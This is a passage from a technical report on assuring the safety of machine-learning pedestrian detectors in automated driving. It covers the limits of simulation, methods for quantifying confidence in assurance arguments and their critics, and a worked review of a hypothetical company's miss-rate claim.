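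*Sim2Val*'s results are encouraging for scenes rebuilt from recordings, but they do not validate new ones. Luo and colleagues measured distances to other vehicles and to the centre of the lane. These can agree closely between the recorded and rebuilt scenes even if the detector picks up a distant pedestrian in only one of them. A validation for the invented claim would have to regenerate recorded encounters, including many that the detector missed, and compare the outcomes for each pedestrian.

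Generative models of traffic behaviour raise a similar problem. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), a baseline generator produced collisions in 1.7% to 4.5% of runs, and a new one in 7.9% to 20%. The higher rates make testing more efficient, but they reflect a generator built to produce risky scenarios. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations of dangerous traffic for biases in behaviour, movement and frequency, and uses real crash records to guide its own simulations.

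### Can simulation support a numerical claim?

The best argument for using simulated failure rates is that a developer needs some estimate before release. Without one, the public bears the risk while the developer gathers road data. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator behind the Autoware study, argues that predefined scenarios can't give a crash rate because they don't follow the distribution of real traffic, but that simulated traffic matching that distribution can. Early road data are also biased. Feng Guo, a statistician quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026), points out that companies choose safe areas for their first services.

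Guo's group tries to estimate a crash rate from very few tests. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 118 cases from 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 crashes, choosing them to include rare situations and weighting them so that together they resemble the full collection. This is a good way to use limited track time. But 118 passes in an ordinary random sample would be compatible with a failure rate of 2.5%, so any much lower figure depends on the assumption that similar cases have the same outcome. The cases describe movements and distances, so they provide little evidence about what a camera would detect.

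Sceptics can reply that a simulator needs much less accuracy to find a fault than to measure a crash rate. In one simulated roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid another vehicle and then got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. The finding was useful even if such encounters were more or less common in the simulator than on the road, whereas a crash rate depends on the frequency and realism of everything in the simulation. *Fail2Drive* presents simulation as a stress test and does not claim that its results transfer directly to the road. Betschinske and colleagues likewise found no method that could fully replace road driving.

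Simulation provides stronger support for a numerical failure rate in planning software than in perception. Developers can compare simulated traffic with recorded speeds, gaps and crashes, and then state a crash rate that holds if perception works and the traffic model is right. For a pedestrian detector with a target of one miss in 10,000, they would also need evidence that the simulator reproduces misses that rare, and none of these studies provides it. The invented company therefore can't subtract simulated encounters from the 29,960 it needs unless it can defend a limit on the simulator's error.

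A confidence argument can still use simulation to compare releases, as long as the release that does better in simulation also does better on the road. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) gives some support for this. When a noisier view from a single camera replaced the simulator's ideal inputs, the safest of three driving programs remained the best, and a test on a full-size vehicle confirmed the order. But with the noisier view, even the best program completed only eight of 30 drives.

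## Combining the evidence and reviewing the argument

Besides a count of misses, the safety case for the invented detector will contain other evidence, which may include a robustness analysis, a study of what the network relies on, records of the development process and expert opinions. None of this evidence provides a failure rate, so nobody can simply add it to the count, but it affects how far people should trust the count.

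### Evidence without a failure rate

Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* sorts doubts using a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is random variation in the world. Level 2 is the uncertainty that a confidence interval can express, which includes the company's 95%. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete, such as whether the test contains enough wet nights. Level 4 concerns whether anyone understands the structure that produces the results, such as whether engineers know what makes a pedestrian hard to recognise.

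Most evidence that doesn't give a failure rate helps at levels 3 and 4. If testers find that the network responds to legs, they know to include people whose legs are hidden. Development records can show that the network in the car is the one that was tested. Expert judgement can supply the prior confidence for conservative Bayesian inference, provided the experts commit to it before they see the results. Since the evidence in each case already supports an assumption or an input of the calculation, the company shouldn't count it again as separate proof of a low miss rate.

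Robustness analysis comes closest to giving a rate. Dong and colleagues look at small regions around recorded images and estimate the share of slightly altered images that still get the correct label, which they call astuteness. They then weight each region by its share of use:

misclassification probability = sum over regions of (share of use) × (1 − astuteness).

A region that accounts for 2% of use and has an astuteness of 99.5% adds one misclassification per 10,000 images. Astuteness requires the correct label as well as a stable one, because a classifier that labels every image a dog is perfectly robust. Dong and colleagues can assume that small alterations don't change the correct label, since images of different classes are much further apart than that in the datasets where researchers have checked. But putting a child in a different coat changes the pixels by more than a small amount,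 so the company would still need evidence about regions without recordings. The formula also treats successive inputs as independent, although frames from the same encounter depend on each other.

### Written arguments and missing premises

The simplest way to express confidence is in words, at each of the claim points from 2019. In Burton and Herd's example of an input monitor, the writer has to argue that engineers can say which inputs count as unfamiliar, that tests of the monitor are relevant although such inputs are rare, and that unfamiliar inputs really do cause failures. A reader can see exactly where the doubt lies but gets no measure of the total doubt, and two reviewers may disagree about whether the argument is good enough.

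A written argument can also leave out a step that everyone takes for granted. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, studied a detector whose boxes sometimes failed to cover the whole pedestrian. To fix this, they used a program that enlarges every box by the largest factors needed on the training images, which were 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height in their example. Their two premises were that the training images faithfully represent the ODD and that the enlarged boxes always cover the labels on those images. From these they wanted to conclude that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians on the road.

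When Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into logic, the conclusion didn't follow, because neither premise stated that the labels cover the pedestrians. An assessor with 100% confidence in both premises could have combined them by formula and reported 100% confidence in an invalid conclusion, so Cheng and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound at best. Their repaired proof still needs a premise about the training images that is far stronger than any developer could defend, and it doesn't cover pedestrians who get no bounding box.

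### Searching for defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes the search for such gaps part of building the case. A defeater is a reason why the argument could be wrong, and Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, as when the invented detector misses 20 people in a new test of 30,000 encounters. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the argument supports the claim. Finding that all the test recordings came from four streets would undercut the argument, though the detector may still be excellent. To find defeaters, they suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim.

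The author has to answer each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that small doubts can add up, since ten minor warnings from a code-checking program may be acceptable when a hundred are not. The search for defeaters finds only those that somebody thinks of, so it works best with reviewers who didn't build the detector.

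### Calculating confidence in the whole argument

Many researchers have tried to calculate a single confidence figure for the main claim. These figures are subjective probabilities, so the classical 95% confidence level from the invented company's zero-miss test can't be an input.

Bayesian networks are one way to combine the evidence. Each node stands for an uncertain statement, and arrows show which statements affect others. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers derive a program and its test oracle from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, the program and the oracle are probably wrong too, and the test may pass a bad program. The pedestrian detector has the same problem when its labels come from a network with similar training data.

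Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect program passes the test 33% of the time, and that this falls to 13% if engineers first make sure the specification is easy to test. But the probabilities in their table give 14% and 8%. The published figures match exactly if an incorrect program passes a bad oracle 86% of the time, but the table has 30%. They describe the inputs as invented and care more about how the parts relate, so the error doesn't undermine their advice. However, it more than doubled the first result, to a figure that still looks plausible.

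Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted, for example by giving 70% to "the labels are good enough" and 10% to "they are not", with 20% uncommitted. Subjective logic, which *CUBICS* uses, can express the same judgement. Both methods separate ignorance from evidence of a fault, but they don't prevent double counting. If two reports each justify 80% belief and leave 20% uncommitted, Dempster's rule of combination gives 96% belief, and it gives the same result if the assessor enters one of those reports twice.

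Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses ordinary probability, with a formula that depends on how the supporting claims relate to each other. The table shows why the choice of formula matters, using three supporting claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Relation between the supporting claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
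| All must be true, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each covers a different third of the risk | Average | 85% |
| All remove the same doubts | Highest value | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

The last formula is the tempting one. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the invented company's claim on the basis of the company's own test, and 90% confident on the basis of an outside laboratory's test. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 99.5% confidence. But both tests used the same recordings, and four percentage points of the doubt about each come from the possibility that those recordings don't resemble the road. If they don't, both tests mislead together. The remaining doubt is

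0.04 + 0.96 × (0.01 / 0.96) × (0.06 / 0.96) ≈ 0.041,

which is eight times as large, and the confidence is 95.9%. The laboratory's work has added less than one percentage point.

Separate recordings wouldn't fully justify the 99.5% either. If the assessor was already 80% confident before seeing any test, both figures include that starting belief. Using Bayes' rule to count it only once gives 97.7%.

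### Critics, replies and the people who do the work

The best-known criticism of such calculations comes from Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report that became a journal article in 2017. They collected 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, they noted what evidence its inventors offered, tried to reproduce the published example, and looked for a variant that gave an implausible result. Only two of the 12 techniques had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced ten of the examples and found counterexamples to nine techniques.

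Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system may enter service. A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but not how often. They accept that an imperfect technique might still do better on average than the alternatives, but say that only controlled experiments or historical studies could show whether it does. That is fair, though written arguments also have little experimental support.

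Bloomfield and Rushby answer that words can mislead as badly as numbers. For example, officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the Challenger disaster as evidence against their position, because managers trusted numerical risk estimates over engineers' worries about the seals. Their main reply is to check the logic and the defeaters before calculating anything. They also argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect the new method.

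*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) chose Assurance 2.0 partly because it promised to meet Graydon and Holloway's objections. With the formulas available at the time, three supporting claims at 48%, 81% and 56% gave an overall confidence of 22% by one calculation and zero by another. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use, because both always gave very low confidence in the main claim. They support the new method with derivations and worked examples, the kind of evidence that Graydon and Holloway found insufficient.

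Practitioners seem to share the doubts. In a 2024 interview study, Diemert, Shortt and Weber asked 19 of them how they gain confidence in a safety case. The most common methods were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. The participants preferred qualitative methods, and they named extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about trustworthiness as barriers to using confidence methods. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the one respondent with a good opinion of quantitative methods had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities. The interviews do not establish whether the qualitative reviews that participants prefer catch more errors.

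Diemert and Weber (2026) responded to the complaint about extra work in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. They modelled a safety case as a regular tree, based its size on six published cases and counted the decisions that three methods require. They assumed that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and each decision about how confidence passes up the tree takes 30 seconds. With sensible defaults for four-fifths of the steps, a case with about 350 nodes would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with Dempster-Shafer theory. Without defaults, Certus needs over 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the Bayesian network.

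Diemert and Weber developed Certus, which describes belief in words such as "high" or "sceptical", and they say they chose the times by intuition. The ranking depends on those times. Dempster-Shafer theory comes last mainly because it needs two entries for each item of evidence, at five minutes each. The assessor has already read the evidence by the second entry, so if that entry took one minute, the total would be about 17 hours. Even 26 hours is far less than the 15,000 hours of driving in the invented company's zero-miss test. A stronger objection to these methods is that nobody has shown their results to be reliable.

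For a driving function, it therefore makes sense to report the statistical bound on its own, defend the bound's assumptions in writing and record the defeaters. A Bayesian network can help explore what happens if two assumptions fail together, but its output shouldn't determine whether the function is released.

### A reviewer's table of assumptions

The bound on the miss rate depends on nine assumptions. A reviewer can take them one at a time.

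| Assumption | Evidence that supports it | Sign that it fails | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure event is valid | Braking and planning calculations for this car | Collisions or near misses in encounters that count as successes | The miss rate no longer limits harm; the company has to redefine a miss and score the recordings again |
| The metric is relevant | A derivation from the score to missed encounters | The score improves and the number of missed encounters doesn't | The score supports no miss rate |
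| The trials are independent | Resampling by drive, street and day | Misses cluster in a few places or days | Divide the number of trials by the design effect |
| The labels are correct | A blind search of raw recordings; staged encounters | People absent from both the labels and the output | The true limit is higher, by a factor that depends on the share of hidden misses |
| The test set is untouched | A log of every run; separate drives for training and testing | Engineers studied the failures, or test scenes resemble training scenes | The stated confidence is invalid, and the company needs new recordings |
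| The profile matches use | Recent unlabelled recordings from the intended routes | Shares of weather, light or road type differ from the test | Reweight the results or use a worst-case bound |
| The tests cover the situations | Counts for each situation; a count of kinds seen only once | New kinds of encounter keep appearing | A good average can hide a complete failure |
| The software is unchanged | Matching version records; tests on the car's own computer | Any change to the network, filters or camera | The old result becomes indirect evidence |
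| The priors are justified | Track record of similar releases; expert opinions recorded before the test | Reasonable experts disagree, and the conclusion changes with them | Recalculate with weaker beliefs or use the classical test |

The metric needs its own row because a detection with a higher score can be less safe. Developers often score detections by the overlap between the predicted box and the labelled one. Cheng and colleagues point out that a box can overlap well and still leave part of the pedestrian outside, while a much larger box scores badly but covers the whole person. If the planner keeps no safety margin around boxes, the larger box is safer.

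The reviewer can calculate factors for clustering, hidden misses and a changed profile, but not for a wrong failure event or for a test set that engineers have used for tuning.

### A worked review

The hypothetical company applies for approval to release version 4.2. Its report lists 75,000 encounters without a miss. Dividing 3.00 by 75,000 gives an upper limit of 0.4 misses per 10,000 encounters, well below the claimed limit of 1. The reviewer checks the software version, the log of test runs and the label audit, and finds nothing wrong.

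The reviewer then asks whether the encounters are independent. Resampling the company's development recordings by street gives a design effect of 2, so the 75,000 encounters count as only 37,500 independent ones. This raises the limit to 0.8, and the claim still holds.

The weather mix has changed as well. The test followed profile P3, in which 3% of encounters happen on wet nights, so it contained 2,250 of them. A trial service with safety drivers has since recorded 6%, because passengers order more rides when it rains. Using Bishop and Povyakalo's rule for tests without failures, and leaving clustering aside, the reviewer gets

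3.00 × 0.06 / 2,250 = 0.8 per 10,000.

If two specialists handled these findings separately, each could report that the claim survives. Together they defeat it. With a design effect of 2, the 2,250 encounters on wet nights count as 1,125, and the limit is

3.00 × 0.06 / 1,125 = 1.6 per 10,000.

The limit may be even higher, because the wet-night encounters came from only 30 nights, with 75 encounters each. If outcomes within a night have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect for wet nights is 1 + 74 × 0.05 = 4.7 and the limit is 3.8 per 10,000.

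Both findings are undercutting defeaters, meaning they show that the record doesn't support the claim. The detector hasn't missed anyone, and its true miss rate may be far below the target, but the company still has to respond to both findings. The figures below use the more favourable limit of 1.6.

### The choices that remain

The company could restrict the ODD to exclude wet nights. The other 72,750 encounters count as 36,375, which gives a limit of 0.82 per 10,000. The claim holds for the smaller ODD as long as the remaining mix of conditions matches the mix in actual use. The company then has to show that the car recognises rain in time and can end a trip safely if rain starts on the way.

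Collecting more data would preserve the full service. The company needs about 3,600 wet-night encounters without a miss and has 2,250. Collecting the other 1,350 would take about 675 hours if the cars go out only on wet nights. If the design effect is 4.7, the company needs about 6,200 more encounters instead of 1,350, unless it spreads them over many more nights.

A monitor, such as a radar that triggers the brakes, could catch some of the misses. If the company divides the 5% risk between the detector's test and the monitor's test, the detector's limit rises to about 2 per 10,000, so the monitor has to catch about half of the detector's misses on wet nights. To test this, the company would have to stage misses, as in the label audit. It would also have to change its claim to cover the detector and monitor together.

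It could also weaken the claim. *Assurance 2.0* notes that an assessor who is 90% confident in a strict claim may be 99% confident in a looser one. But the limit of one miss in 10,000 was derived from a tolerable collision rate, and 1.6 misses per 10,000 would put collisions 60% above that rate. The looser claim is acceptable only if something else makes a miss less dangerous. If slower driving reduced the share of misses that end in a collision from 5% to 3%, the limit would rise to 1.67 misses per 10,000, and the existing record would be just enough to support the claim.

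The reviewer should refuse the release if the company can't make any of these changes work, or if engineers have tuned the detector on the test recordings and there are no new ones. Even after approval, Burton and Herd expect a developer to restrict a function or withdraw it from service when its assumptions stop holding, until the developer has made a new argument that accounts for the changes.
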